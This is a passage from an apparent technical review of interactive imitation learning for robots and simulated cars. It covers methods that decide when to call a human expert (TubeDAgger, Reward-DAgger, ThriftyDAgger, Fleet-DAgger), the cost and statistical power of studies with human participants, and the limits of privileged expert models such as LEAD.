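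They tested the method on simulated walking and balancing tasks with trained networks as experts, and counted the switches of control until the learner could do each task alone:

| Task | LazyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | TubeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" | 242 | 220 | 187 |
| Running "cheetah" | 536 | 109 | 84 |
| Balancing one pole | 1,426 | 284 | 32 |
| Balancing two linked poles | 2,327 | 0 | 0 |

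The result for one pole is clear. For the ant, LazyDAgger's count varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 201) that the difference means little, and on the last task neither EnsembleDAgger nor TubeDAgger needed the expert at all. An appendix gives different counts for the same comparison, such as 172, 235 and 10 for the ant. TubeDAgger's count is still the lowest, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. TubeDAgger's final score was also somewhat lower than the other two methods' scores on the ant and the cheetah.

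A tube indexed by time works only if the robot matches the expert's timing. If a car waits ten seconds for a pedestrian, the gate from then on compares the car's position with where the expert would have been ten seconds later in the journey, and calls the expert although nothing is wrong. Lemmel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest methods that would work out the alignment during the run.

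The method depends just as much on the tube's width. If the tube is too narrow, the expert is in control nearly all the time, as in behaviour cloning, and if it is too wide, the learner stops calling the expert before it is good enough. The thresholds matter too, although the researchers present the method as needing no tuning for each task. On the cheetah, one version scored about 7,300 with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, but below zero with 0.9 and 1.

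Building the tube also takes expert time, which the switch counts don't include. The published settings use batches of 512 expert runs from selected starting points, with another batch if the first doesn't give enough confidence. A trained network can do this easily, but a person whose demonstrations lasted 17 seconds each, as in Cowling's experiment, would need nearly two and a half hours for the first batch, not counting resets.

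When a robot has to fit parts together, it can use contact force to decide when to call the expert. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to predict the forces on the robot's hand as well as its movements. The robot calls a person when the predicted and measured forces differ by more than a set amount, for instance because a plug has hit the edge of its socket. It then pauses, and the person guides it by hand through a short correction.

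On five insertion tasks, the force gate caught every failure, and on average 98.8% of its alarms were correct, compared with 73–76% for alarms based on three other signals. But Huang and colleagues chose each threshold so that the gate would catch every failure, apparently in the same 50 runs they used for testing, so the 100% detection rate is no evidence that the gate would do so in new runs.

The rate of correct alarms can also make a gate look better than it is when the robot usually fails. On the real USB task, the policy succeeded only 4% of the time, so an alarm that always sounded would have been right in about 96% of runs. The real two-pin plug is a better test because the policy succeeded in 68% of attempts. On that task, all of the force gate's alarms were correct, compared with 36–50% of alarms from the other signals.

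### Reward-DAgger and the estimate of progress

The force gate needs a separate threshold for each task, but Reward-DAgger, from October 2026, uses one setting for all tasks. It relies on a *reward model*, a large network that uses camera images and a written instruction to estimate how much of a task the robot has completed, from 0 to 1. Because the model was trained on many tasks, developers don't have to train a new gate for each one.

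Li and colleagues look for two signs of failure. If the robot drops an object, the estimate falls quickly, and if it keeps missing a grasp, the estimate stops rising. To detect either, they calculate the *rank correlation* between the estimates and time. It is +1 if the estimates rise at every step, −1 if they fall at every step, and near 0 if there is no trend. The gate calls the expert in either of two cases:

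- Over the last 75 estimates, the correlation is below −0.9 and progress has fallen by at least 0.05 from its highest point.
- Over the last 225 estimates, the correlation is below 0.

The minimum fall of 0.05 keeps the learner from calling the expert over a tiny but steady decline. Both rules are useful because the short window alone could not reach high accuracy on three of four simulated tasks, and the long window alone usually took longer to detect a failure.

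The gate has to fire later to be more accurate. Li and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failed runs in which the gate fires and the share of successful runs in which it doesn't. At a balanced accuracy of 0.80, the gate fired on average about 20% of the way through the time allowed for the task. At 0.95, it fired between 30% and 45% of the way through. A developer who wants few false alarms therefore has to let failing runs continue for longer.

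Li and colleagues ran two rounds of corrections and retraining on four tasks with a real robot arm. They compared Reward-DAgger with ThriftyDAgger and with Diff-DAgger, a method that derives the learner's uncertainty from how its policy generates movements. The table gives success rates without help, each from 20 runs.

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
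| Stack one block on another | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker into a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Successes in all 80 runs | 39 | 51 | 42 | 44 |

On the stacking task, the difference between 80% and 55% is five runs out of 20, which could easily be chance. Even over all 80 runs, a lead of seven or nine successes isn't conclusive. The evidence that Reward-DAgger improved on the starting policy is somewhat stronger, since its success rate rose on every task. The other methods often called the expert during runs that were going well, especially in the early rounds.

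Reward-DAgger also had the highest return on human effort in 9 of the 12 comparisons on the real robot. These scores depend partly on the annotator's judgement of which runs the expert could still have rescued.

The gate's main weakness is that it reacts only after a failure has begun. Li and colleagues say that this limits its use where the risk is high or recovery is difficult, and they suggest adding a model that predicts what will happen next. For example, a car that approaches a junction too fast still makes good progress until it crashes. AIM and the version of SafeDAgger that predicts one second ahead are in principle better suited to such cases, but the experiments on both used simulated cars and experts that responded instantly.

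### One person and several robots

A gate saves the most time if one person can look after several robots. *ThriftyDAgger* tests this with ten people, each supervising three simulated robots that were threading rings over pegs. Between calls, they played a card-matching game as a stand-in for other work that needs concentration. When a chime sounded, they switched to the robot's screen and helped until no robot was waiting, then went back to the game. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots, so they did not play the game.

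Each participant tried all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps per method. The last column is the time spent on the robots divided by the number of completed tasks. For HG-DAgger, that time is the whole session.

| Method | Calls or takeovers | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Time at the controls | Whole session | Human time per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – | 533 s | 793 s | 155 s |
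| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 s | 613 s | 149 s |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 s | 610 s | 81 s |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 s | 626 s | 40 s |

With ThriftyDAgger, people completed 80% more robot tasks and found 58% more pairs in the game than with the next best method. They also reported less mental effort and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger. SafeDAgger interrupted them so often that they made little progress in the game, and they felt that it kept interrupting them for nearly the same situation. HG-DAgger's session took longer partly because the computer needed more time to display three robots at once.

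SafeDAgger needed almost as much human time per completed task as constant supervision did, so a gate that frees the person from watching constantly doesn't necessarily save time.

Even with the best method, people spent 58% of the session at the controls, more than the number of robots suggests. If the need for help grew in proportion to the number of robots, about five robots would occupy one person completely.

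Queues would form well before that. In the study, each robot needed a person roughly a fifth of the time. If the robots need help independently, at least two of three need it at once about 10% of the time, and at least two of five about 26% of the time.

In this simulation a robot could wait safely, and the program paused until the person pressed a key. Slow reactions therefore took up more of the person's time but never caused an accident. The test shows that good gating helps people divide their attention, but it can't show how many moving vehicles one person could supervise.

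When several robots call at once, somebody or something has to choose between them. Fleet-DAgger is a rule for sharing a few supervisors among many robots. At every time step, it gives each robot a priority score and then assigns people as follows:

1. A person who has just started helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, so that people don't jump back and forth.
2. After that, the person stays only if the robot still has high priority.
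3. Anyone who is free goes to the robot with the highest priority among those without help.
4. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if somebody is free.

Hoque and colleagues tried several ways of scoring the robots. The best overall puts robots that have already failed and need a physical reset first, then robots whose policy is uncertain, then robots that are likely to fail soon. For an initial period, however, it leaves failed robots where they are, because the policy is still so poor that a reset robot would soon fail again. The supervisors' time is better spent on corrections that improve the policy for the whole fleet.

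In simulations of 100 robots with ten supervisors, this scoring gave up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the alternatives. Two of the three tasks had robots walk, and the third had a robot hand turn a cube. On the cube task, however, the scoring led to more dropped cubes, perhaps because every reset gave the hand another chance to drop one.

The advantage was small in a test with four real robot arms and two people, who pushed small blocks to a target by remote control. One reason may be that people often choose arbitrarily between equally good actions. The policy then becomes uncertain which to copy, and the robot calls for help it doesn't need.

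The supervisors in the large simulation were trained networks, and the underlying model assumes that people always know what is going on and can move between robots without delay. This assumption makes $L$ zero in ThriftyDAgger's formula for the burden. The simulation therefore can't show whether ten people could look after 100 robots.

The order of priorities also reflects the aim of getting as much work as possible from each hour of human help. Robots that have already stopped get help before robots that are about to fail, which makes sense if a failure means a dropped cube and an idle machine. A fleet of cars would need to put imminent danger first, because a car stopped safely at the roadside can wait for help.

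## Why are studies with human participants so expensive?

Studies with human participants are expensive partly because a person has to sit at the controls for every training run. A trained network can act as the expert in a hundred runs overnight, so researchers often use one to compare methods. Before a human study can start, researchers also need to get ethical approval, recruit participants and teach them the task. People differ from one another and improve with practice, which makes it harder to tell whether one method is better than another.

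### Approval, recruitment and practice

Universities normally require an ethics board to approve a study before recruitment begins, and participants must then give informed consent. Peng and colleagues, who developed PVP, paid five students, limited each experiment to an hour and required at least three hours' rest afterwards. They used only simulators to avoid any physical risk to the participants. One approval can cover more than one study. The Predictive Preference Learning study by Cai and colleagues, which shared some researchers with the PVP study, lists the same approval number as that study.

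Participants' pay is often a small part of a study's cost. In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) recruited 39 people through flyers and a pool of research participants to teach a simulated racing car to drive. Each person received $15 plus a bonus of up to $5 based on how fast their policy drove. The average was about $18, for a total of about $700. If a researcher paid $40 an hour spends an hour with each participant, that adds $1,560. Building the interface and applying for approval add further labor costs.

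Studies cost more when they need specialists. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) studied how a computer can teach people to race in a driving simulator. Most of the 50 participants were university students, but the researchers also hired a professional racing coach at $75 an hour. The coach watched recordings of 20 participants and judged which skill each should practise first. Each person drove five laps of up to three minutes, so watching all the laps at normal speed would take up to five hours and cost up to $375.

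Not everyone who signs up provides usable data. Of Zhu and colleagues' 39 participants, four did not finish and the researchers removed one, leaving 34. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, Islam, Das and colleagues (2023) ran their study through a website, where people helped five simulated drones defend an airport. Thirty people consented, but only 11 gave demonstrations and completed the survey. To get 20 usable participants, a team would need to recruit about 23 people at the rate in Zhu and colleagues' study and about 55 at the rate in Islam and colleagues'. Islam and colleagues also had too few human demonstrations for one experiment, so they combined 500 of them with 2,000 from a trained network.

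Zhu and colleagues excluded one participant, whose policy drove slightly worse than one that always steers left and scored more than three standard deviations below the mean. Excluding this participant gives a better picture of the typical user, but a developer of a safety-critical system also needs to know how often people train policies that bad.

Practice makes participants more alike, but it takes time. Peng and colleagues asked for at least ten successful runs before the main experiment, and the Predictive Preference Learning study asked for ten in a row, which is much stricter. For a person who succeeds in a share $p$ of runs, independently each time, ten successes in a row take on average

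$$\frac{1-p^{10}}{p^{10}(1-p)}\ \text{runs}.$$

A person who succeeds 95% of the time, as the human drivers in that study did, needs about 13 runs to get ten successes in a row. At 80%, it takes about 42 runs, compared with 12 or 13 for ten successes in any order. The strict rule therefore favours good drivers, and the results may not hold for poor ones. Zhu and colleagues wanted ordinary users, so they asked for only three good laps in a row and let people move on after 20 attempts. Practice took about four minutes on average.

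### Every new method needs new human input

Researchers can train a new form of behaviour cloning on demonstrations recorded for earlier work. Corrections are harder to reuse, because the learner's own mistakes determine which situations the expert has to correct. A new method makes different mistakes, so people have to supervise it from the beginning. Changing one setting of an old method can also make new supervision necessary.

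The number of training sessions is the product of the numbers of methods, tasks, participants and repetitions. *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on two simulated robot tasks with ten participants, which required 80 sessions. Each session produced 30 recordings of the task, so people had to perform or supervise up to 2,400 recordings. A fifth method would have raised that maximum by 600. Five of the participants also took part in tests of two further tasks on a real robot.

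Studies with human participants need so many sessions that researchers have to cut back somewhere. In the main driving experiment for PVP, people supervised PVP, two altered versions of it and three rival methods. One session with each of the six came to 256,500 steps in total, or about seven hours at the reported pace of 37,000 steps an hour. Because of the time required, the results for the three rival methods have no error bars.

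The Predictive Preference Learning study used shorter sessions of 10,000 steps, and its main method took 12 minutes to train. If the other six interactive methods took as long, training all seven methods five times also took about seven hours. The shorter sessions made it possible to measure how much the results varied, but they can't show which method is best after longer training.

Zhang and colleagues used only one person to test the design of their own method. That person supervised 42 sessions, which covered seven variants on both simulated tasks, three times each. The results show how the variants compare for that person. Having ten people supervise each variant once on each task would have taken 140 sessions.

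### People change during a study

In Srivastava and colleagues' study, 30 people drove eight timed laps, with five minutes of practice before the last three. Participants coached by the computer during practice were 29 seconds a lap faster at the end than at the start. Those who practised alone were 11 seconds faster, although that smaller change could be due to chance. If everyone in a comparison uses method A before method B, this kind of improvement makes B look better than it is.

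In Islam and colleagues' comparison, every participant first controlled all five drones for 30–40 episodes, then spent another 30–40 episodes correcting drones that had already learned the task. Participants found correcting less mentally demanding, less rushed and less frustrating. But by then they also knew the interface and the enemy's behaviour, so some of the difference may come from practice.

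Varying the order from person to person reduces the problem. *Interactive Imitation Learning in State-Space* (Jauhri, Celemin and Kober, 2020) reports 22 sets of trials on three simulated tasks. In each set, a person operated the system in two ways and taught a policy in two ways, and the order varied. The order is perfectly balanced only if each of these four activities comes first, second, third and last equally often, which requires the number of people to be a multiple of four. Two of the tasks had eight participants each, but the third had only six, so its order could be balanced only approximately.

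Another solution is to assign each person to only one method. Practice with one method then can't affect the results of another, but the study needs more people.

| Study | Took part | In the main comparison | Who tried what | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues (PVP) | 5 | 5 | Several methods each, in random order | At most an hour per experiment |
| Cai and colleagues (Predictive Preference Learning) | 5 | 5 | Order not stated | 12 minutes to train the main method |
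| Zhang and colleagues | 10 | 10 in simulation, 5 on real robots | Four methods each, in random order | 30 recordings per method and task |
| Zhu and colleagues | 39 | 34 | One method each | 28 or 36 minutes on average, depending on the method |
| Islam and colleagues | 30 | 11 | Full control, then correction | Two rounds of 30–40 minutes |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 50 | 30 | Coaching or practice alone | Up to 29 minutes of driving |
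| Jauhri and colleagues | 22 sets of trials | 22 sets of trials | Four activities each, in varying order | Until performance stopped improving |

Srivastava and colleagues studied 50 people, but they used the first 20 to choose between a strong and a weak form of computer assistance. Only the other 30 took part in the main comparison, which tested the coaching.

### How many people are enough?

The *statistical power* of a study is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. If each person tries two methods, the number of people needed is roughly

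$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}+2.$$

Here $d$ is the average difference between a person's two scores, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% target. The extra 2 corrects for small samples.

| Difference in standard deviations | People needed if each tries both methods | People needed if each tries one |
|---|---|---|
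| 1.7 | 5 | 14 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 128 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 352 |

Both columns assume that scores roughly follow a bell curve. The last column also assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the scores that one person would get with the two methods.

A study in which ten people each try both methods is likely to detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which is enough for some purposes. On the simpler simulated task in Zhang and colleagues' study, for example, the average workload score fell from 56.5 to 25.3 out of 100. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the drop is about 2.7 standard deviations, which a study of that size can easily detect.

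The evidence from the real robot is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.01 for the lower workload across all four tasks, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With five people, the smallest possible two-sided p-value from this test is 2/32, or about 0.06, even if all five preferred the new method. The reported value therefore cannot apply to either real task on its own.

Zhu and colleagues had just enough people to detect a difference of one standard deviation. Participants who could give instructions provided 44% less demonstration data but took 36 minutes on average, compared with 28 for the others. The researchers found no evidence of a real difference in time, but the gap is only about 0.56 standard deviations, and reliably detecting a gap of that size takes about 50 people per group. They therefore can't rule out that giving instructions saved demonstrations but took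 extra time.

Comparing more methods requires even more participants. Four methods make six pairs, and each comparison could produce a false alarm. The simplest correction divides the accepted 5% risk of a false alarm by six, which increases the number of people needed by about half.

Yes-or-no results need especially large samples. Suppose each person trains one policy, which either passes a safety test or fails. If 60% of people succeed with one method and 80% with another, the number needed per method is about

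$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.8\times0.2)}{(0.8-0.6)^2}\approx 80.$$

This assumes that the results are independent and that nobody uses both methods. With 20 people per method, a study would miss the difference about 70% of the time.

Testing each policy more often is no substitute for recruiting more people, because another run of the same policy adds little information about how well the next person would teach. Zhu and colleagues ran each of their 34 policies from 470 starting positions on ten unfamiliar tracks, almost 16,000 runs in total. The group with instructions scored 8.1 points higher on average speed, but the 95% confidence interval still ran from 1.8 to 14.4. The researchers did not treat all the runs as independent, which would have made the result look much more certain than it was.

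### Where the time goes

Cai and colleagues used a trained network as the expert when they compared AIM with five other methods in the MetaDrive simulator. Training all six methods once took about 26,800 steps in total. A person could have supervised this training in about 43 minutes at PVP's pace of 37,000 steps an hour, or in 32 minutes at the faster pace of the Predictive Preference Learning sessions.

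Time spent supervising is therefore not the main obstacle to using people. If consent, instructions, practice and questionnaires take an hour per person, ten people who each try all six methods once spend about seven hours supervising and ten hours on everything else.

The imbalance between supervising and everything else is much greater in a study large enough for yes-or-no results. Testing six methods with 80 different people each takes 480 participants, who spend a total of 58 hours supervising and 480 hours on everything else. Paying them $18 each costs $8,640, and paying a researcher $40 an hour to be present throughout costs about $21,500. A method that learns from half as many steps would reduce the participants' total time by only about 5%.

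These figures are based on the person watching every step, although three of the six methods call the expert only when the learner needs help. They leave out failed sessions and software faults. A real robot would add time for resetting the scene and for repairs, and a team with only one robot could not run sessions at the same time.

### What only people can reveal

A program that supplies the right action never gets tired, so it can't show how hard a method is to use. Zhang and colleagues' method passes most of the operating to an automatic assistant, while the person watches and steps in near a failure. This reduced the share of actions that people performed by a factor of nine or ten, but their workload scores fell only by about half:

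| Task | Best rival method | Easy-IIL |
|---|---|---|
| Put a basketball through a hoop (simulated) | 56.5 | 25.3 |
| Put a chicken leg in a saucepan and cover it (simulated) | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Hang up a cup (real robot) | 62.5 | 28.8 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker and close it (real robot) | 81.7 | 38.3 |

Watching may account for much of the remaining workload.

The scores come from the same NASA questionnaire that Mandlekar and colleagues used, but on a different scale, so the two sets are not comparable. Half the score also doesn't necessarily mean half the effort. The answers may be biased too, because participants know which method they are using and may guess which one the researchers hope will do better.

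Workload also depends on the task. Jauhri and colleagues had people correct a learner by indicating either where it should move or how its command should change. Indicating where to move reduced mental demand by about 40% when people taught a computer to balance a pole, and by 16% when they taught a simulated arm to reach a target. When they taught a spacecraft to land, mental demand was the same for both methods, but indicating where to move caused more frustration. A study that used only the pole task would have overstated the method's benefit.

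Using a program in place of a human supervisor can also hide the effect of human delay. In theory, the supervisor sees the learner's next action and decides whether to allow it. A trained network can do this for every action. Peng and colleagues could let people do it in a grid world, which waited for the person to respond. In their driving tests, there was no time to show people each action before the car carried it out, so they had to judge from what the car was already doing.

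People and the programs that stand in for them also intervene at different rates. In the Predictive Preference Learning study, people training PVP drove 4,900 of 10,000 steps, while a trained network in the same role drove only 2,500. Estimating human effort from the network would have given about half the true figure.

People also do things the designers did not plan for. Some of Zhu and colleagues' participants could not reliably finish a lap, so they demonstrated the track in separate pieces. Others learned terms from the program's description of its own strategy and used them in their instructions. A simulated expert would do these things only if someone had programmed it to.

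Whether people trust a policy for good reasons is harder to measure. Zhu and colleagues asked participants how well they expected their policies to drive. The group given instructions gave higher ratings on the familiar track. On unfamiliar tracks, this group's policies were also faster, but its ratings were not clearly higher. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people did not recognise what made these policies work on new tracks. However, the difference in ratings was about 0.3 standard deviations, and a study would need about 350 people to detect that reliably.

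Participants' reports can also differ from their performance. One participant in Srivastava and colleagues' study felt no improvement while practising steering with the computer's help, but noticed it in the laps afterwards. Questionnaires taken during training may therefore underrate a demanding but effective method. For a safety-critical task, researchers need to measure performance as well as ask about it.

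### Using participants' time well

A team can recruit more people or ask each person to repeat the comparison. Suppose that preparing one person takes an hour and that training one policy with each of two methods takes 24 minutes. Suppose also that the difference between the methods varies as much from person to person as between one person's sessions. The designs below then measure the average difference with equal precision.

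| Comparisons per person | People | Total participant time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 28 hours |
| 2 | 15 | 27 hours |
| 5 | 12 | 36 hours |
| 10 | 11 | 55 hours |

It is reasonable to have each participant do the comparison twice, especially if recruitment is difficult. More repetition wastes time, and a study with ten or fewer participants never reaches this precision, however often they repeat the comparison. Repetition is more useful if participants differ less from one another.

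Researchers should also decide before recruitment how large a difference would matter in practice, because that determines how many people they need. A study of five people can reveal that a method exhausts them or that the interface is confusing, but it can't establish that two methods are equally safe.

Besides separating driving from watching, a paper should report how long practice took, how many people dropped out and whom the researchers excluded. If the people who struggled most are missing from the results, a method will look easier to use than it is.

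The largest saving comes from testing fewer methods with people. Seven methods make 21 pairs to compare, while two make one. A team can use a program to eliminate the weakest methods and then spend its whole participant budget on the best two. This works only if the program ranks the methods roughly as people would.

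## Can a trained model stand in for the human expert?

Many comparisons of interactive methods use an *expert model*, a program or trained network that supplies the expert's actions in place of a person. Cai and colleagues used one to test AIM, their robot-gated method, because experiments with human participants take a lot of time and the results vary greatly between trials. Fatigue doesn't affect an expert model, and researchers can repeat an experiment with it as often as they like.

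A trained model can also supply an action at every step, even while the learner is in control. A person could do this only by steering along with the learner throughout training. In Zhang and Cho's driving study, plain DAgger used up to 1.17 million labels. At ten labels a second, that is more than 32 hours of uninterrupted steering.

Li and colleagues tested Reward-DAgger in simulation, where a trained network made the corrections, and on a real robot, where a person made them. In simulation, they compared six methods on four tasks, with three rounds of corrections and three repetitions. At 3,000 expert steps per round, that comes to 648,000 steps. On the real robot, they compared three methods over two rounds.

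### Where expert models come from

Zhang and Cho hand-coded a controller to serve as the expert. It read the car's position, heading and speed, and the distances to other cars, directly from the simulator. It kept to its lane and accelerated to the speed limit. If a slower car was in front, it changed lanes when there was room and braked when there wasn't. Such a controller needs no training, but somebody has to be able to write down the rules. The same controller also drove the 40 other cars on each training track, so the learner trained only among cars that followed the same simple rules.

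AIM's expert was a network trained by reinforcement learning for 20 million steps, or about 556 hours of simulated driving at ten steps a second. Each method in the comparison used at most 2,000 expert-involved steps, or 3 minutes 20 seconds. Training this expert takes computing time instead of a driver's time, but it also requires a simulator in which crashes do no harm. When Peng and colleagues trained the same type of network (PPO-Lagrangian) for only a million steps, it was in a collision during about 11,600 of them.

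Reinforcement learning also requires a reward function. The standard one in MetaDrive, as Peng and colleagues describe it, gives one point per metre of progress and up to 0.1 points per step for speed. Arriving earns 10 points, leaving the road loses 5, and a separate term covers collisions. The penalty for leaving the road therefore cancels only five metres of progress, although leaving also ends the trip and any further reward. Somebody had to choose these numbers, a step that imitation learning is meant to avoid. When Peng and colleagues added the simulator's reward to PVP, which otherwise learns only from people's takeovers, the success rate was 0.755, compared with 0.857 without it. They suspect that the reward does not match what people want from a driver.

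Li and colleagues used a large pretrained policy, a version of π0.5, as their simulated expert. This saved them from training an expert from scratch, but π0.5 learned from robot data that other people had supplied. The simulated expert also could not rescue every failed attempt. They found six simulated tasks on which the learner succeeded only some of the time, and used the four on which the expert could reliably recover from common failures. They also counted only successful corrections towards the 3,000 steps. Their results therefore provide little evidence about failures that are hard to repair, which a human supervisor would still have to deal with.

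*ExpertGen* (2026) combines several of these sources to train robots:

1. A policy learns from demonstrations that a computer generated in simulation. These are often safe and fairly successful, but they cover few situations and contain little recovery from mistakes.
2. Reinforcement learning improves this policy in many simulations at once, with a reward only for completing the task. The policy has direct access to the simulator's state.
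3. The improved policy serves as the expert in DAgger and teaches a second policy that has only camera images.

A program generates the demonstrations in simulation, so nobody has to operate a robot, but people still have to build the simulation, the program and the test for success.

A learner that only copies an expert model also copies its mistakes. Zhang and Cho acknowledge this limit and suggest further training by reinforcement learning. AIM's expert reached its destination on 84% of trips, so even a perfect copy of it would fail on about one trip in six. The people who recorded demonstrations for Peng and colleagues succeeded on 97% of trips, failing about one-fifth as often as AIM's expert. The policy that people trained with PVP succeeded on 85.7%, slightly more than AIM's expert, but the two studies differ too much for that small gap to be meaningful.

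### Driving experts that see everything

Simulated driving relies heavily on *privileged* experts, which have information that the finished policy lacks. In *Learning by cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) split the problem of driving from camera images into two stages. They first trained an expert that could access the exact road layout and every road user's position. This expert then taught a policy that had only camera images. The first stage deals with how to drive, so the second can concentrate on interpreting images. The resulting policy was the first to complete every task in the original benchmark of the CARLA simulator, and it committed about a tenth as many infractions as earlier systems.

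*End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) introduced Roach, an expert trained by reinforcement learning on a map-like view from above. For each image, Roach's student learned not only from a single correct action but also from the probabilities Roach assigned to different actions, its estimates of how well the drive was going, and its internal representation of the scene. Using one camera, the student matched Roach on a benchmark with dense traffic.

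Much current work in CARLA uses PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that plans a route on the lane map, predicts collisions from other vehicles' exact positions and speeds, and brakes to avoid them. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) describes how the field came to rely on such experts. At first, better experts produced better students, so researchers tried to make their experts drive as well as possible. Once the experts scored highly, most researchers stopped changing them and worked on the students, whose performance then levelled off well below the experts'.

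One problem is that the expert reacts to things the student can't see. Suppose one parked van in 50 hides a pedestrian. The expert knows which one and brakes early, but all 50 vans look alike in the camera images, so the student learns to drive past parked vans without braking. The recordings also contain few examples of hard braking for a pedestrian who has just appeared, because the expert has always slowed down by then.

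Nguyen and colleagues call this *visibility asymmetry*. They distinguish it from *uncertainty asymmetry*, which arises because the expert knows other vehicles' speeds exactly and can leave very small safety margins. A student that must estimate those speeds from images cannot safely do the same. In *intent asymmetry*, the expert has a detailed route, while the student may get only one point to aim for.

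To address the first two mismatches, they changed PDM-Lite into a new expert, LEAD, that drives more as a careful student would have to:

- It ignores pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, and takes the weather and time of day into account.
- It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain.
- It brakes near visible hazards even if the exact speeds predict no collision.
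- It leaves more room for oncoming traffic when it turns across a junction.

They then trained the same student on equal amounts of data from each expert and tested it on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about 2 km. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions. The student scored 22.5 with PDM-Lite's data and 34.1 with LEAD's, although both experts scored 73. An expert's own score is therefore a poor predictor of its student's score. On Bench2Drive, which has much shorter routes, switching from PDM-Lite's data to LEAD's raised the student's score only from 83.6 to 84.9.

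The student improved further when Nguyen and colleagues changed how it used its target point and gave it three points instead of one. With more data and sensors as well, it still did not match the experts:

| Test | Best student | Rule-based expert |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, 220 routes of about 150 m: driving score | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| Bench2Drive: routes completed without an infraction | 86.8% | 96.6% |
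| Longest6 v2: driving score | 62 | 73 |
| Town13, 20 routes averaging 12 km in an unfamiliar town: score adjusted for distance | 4.0 | 58.5 |

The expert is PDM-Lite in the last row and LEAD in the others. The gap is small on short routes and very large in the unfamiliar town, where mistakes have more time to accumulate. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to behaviour cloning itself and suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning as remedies. Even with perfect information, PDM-Lite scored only 58.5 in Town13.

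LEAD may not have saved much human labour. Its larger dataset contains 73 hours of driving, which people paid $25 an hour could have recorded for about $1,825 in wages, although some of the recordings would probably have been unusable. The programmers who decided what the expert should be able to see, and how cautiously it should drive, may well have cost more. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this work has to suit the setting. The main economic advantage is that the expert is reusable. It can produce new data overnight when a team changes its cameras, and other teams can use it because the code is public.

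A privileged expert also can't simply replace a human driver on a real road, where no computer has the exact position of everyone nearby. The Roach paper lists several gaps to close before Roach could label real driving, above all the unrealistic behaviour of simulated road users. When Nguyen and colleagues added simulated data to training for tests on real recordings, they used only the labels that describe the scene. They left out LEAD's driving because its style differs from that of the human drivers in the recordings. The simulated data raised the score on one of these tests from 7.51 to 7.76, compared with 8.10 for human driving, but people still supplied all the driving examples.

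### The same methods with a network and with people

Cai and colleagues, who studied AIM, and Peng and colleagues, who studied PVP, tested three of the same methods in MetaDrive. Cai's team used a trained network as the expert, while Peng's team used a person with a keyboard.

| Method | Training steps, network | Share driven by the network | Success rate | Training steps, people | Share driven by people | Success rate |
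|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 2,000 | 100% | 0.33 | 30,000 | 100% | 0.073 |
| HG-DAgger | 2,000 | 45% | 0.61 | 51,000 | 76% | 0.045 |
| PVP | 2,000 | 19% | 0.62 | 40,000 | 37% | 0.857 |

HG-DAgger and PVP did equally well when the network stood in for the human expert, but with people, PVP was by far the best of the three methods and HG-DAgger was the worst.

The studies are not directly comparable. The sessions with people were at least 15 times as long. Cai and colleagues repeated each method five times, while Peng and colleagues' result for HG-DAgger has no error bars. The methods may also have differed. According to the AIM paper, every interactive method in its comparison trained its policy by plain imitation of the expert's steps. If this includes PVP, the version tested lacked the learning rule that distinguishes PVP from HG-DAgger, so their tie is unsurprising.

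This objection doesn't apply to behaviour cloning or HG-DAgger, which learn by plain imitation in both studies. For behaviour cloning, people supplied 15 times as many labels as the network, but the success rate was less than a quarter as high. For HG-DAgger, they supplied about 43 times as many, and the success rate was less than a tenth as high. One likely reason is that the network is easier to copy, because it responds consistently to much the same numbers that the learner receives, while a person looks at a screen, presses keys and may steer differently the next time.

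People also drove a much larger share of the steps than the network did, as in the Predictive Preference Learning study. This was true even though the sessions with people were longer, and the expert should drive a smaller share of a longer session because the learner improves.

The comparison shows how misleading a test with an expert model could be, though it can't show how much worse people are as teachers. A developer who saw only the results with the model would have no reason to choose PVP over HG-DAgger. With real drivers, HG-DAgger would then take more than an hour of a person's time and produce a policy that reaches its destination on about one trip in 22.

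The AIM paper reports a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in "human take-over cost" and learning efficiency, but no person took over in its experiments. Cai and colleagues list this as a limitation and say they assume an expert who always acts correctly. Their results are good evidence that AIM needs fewer actions from a fast, consistent expert, but it is still an open question whether it saves a person's time.

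### What expert models leave out

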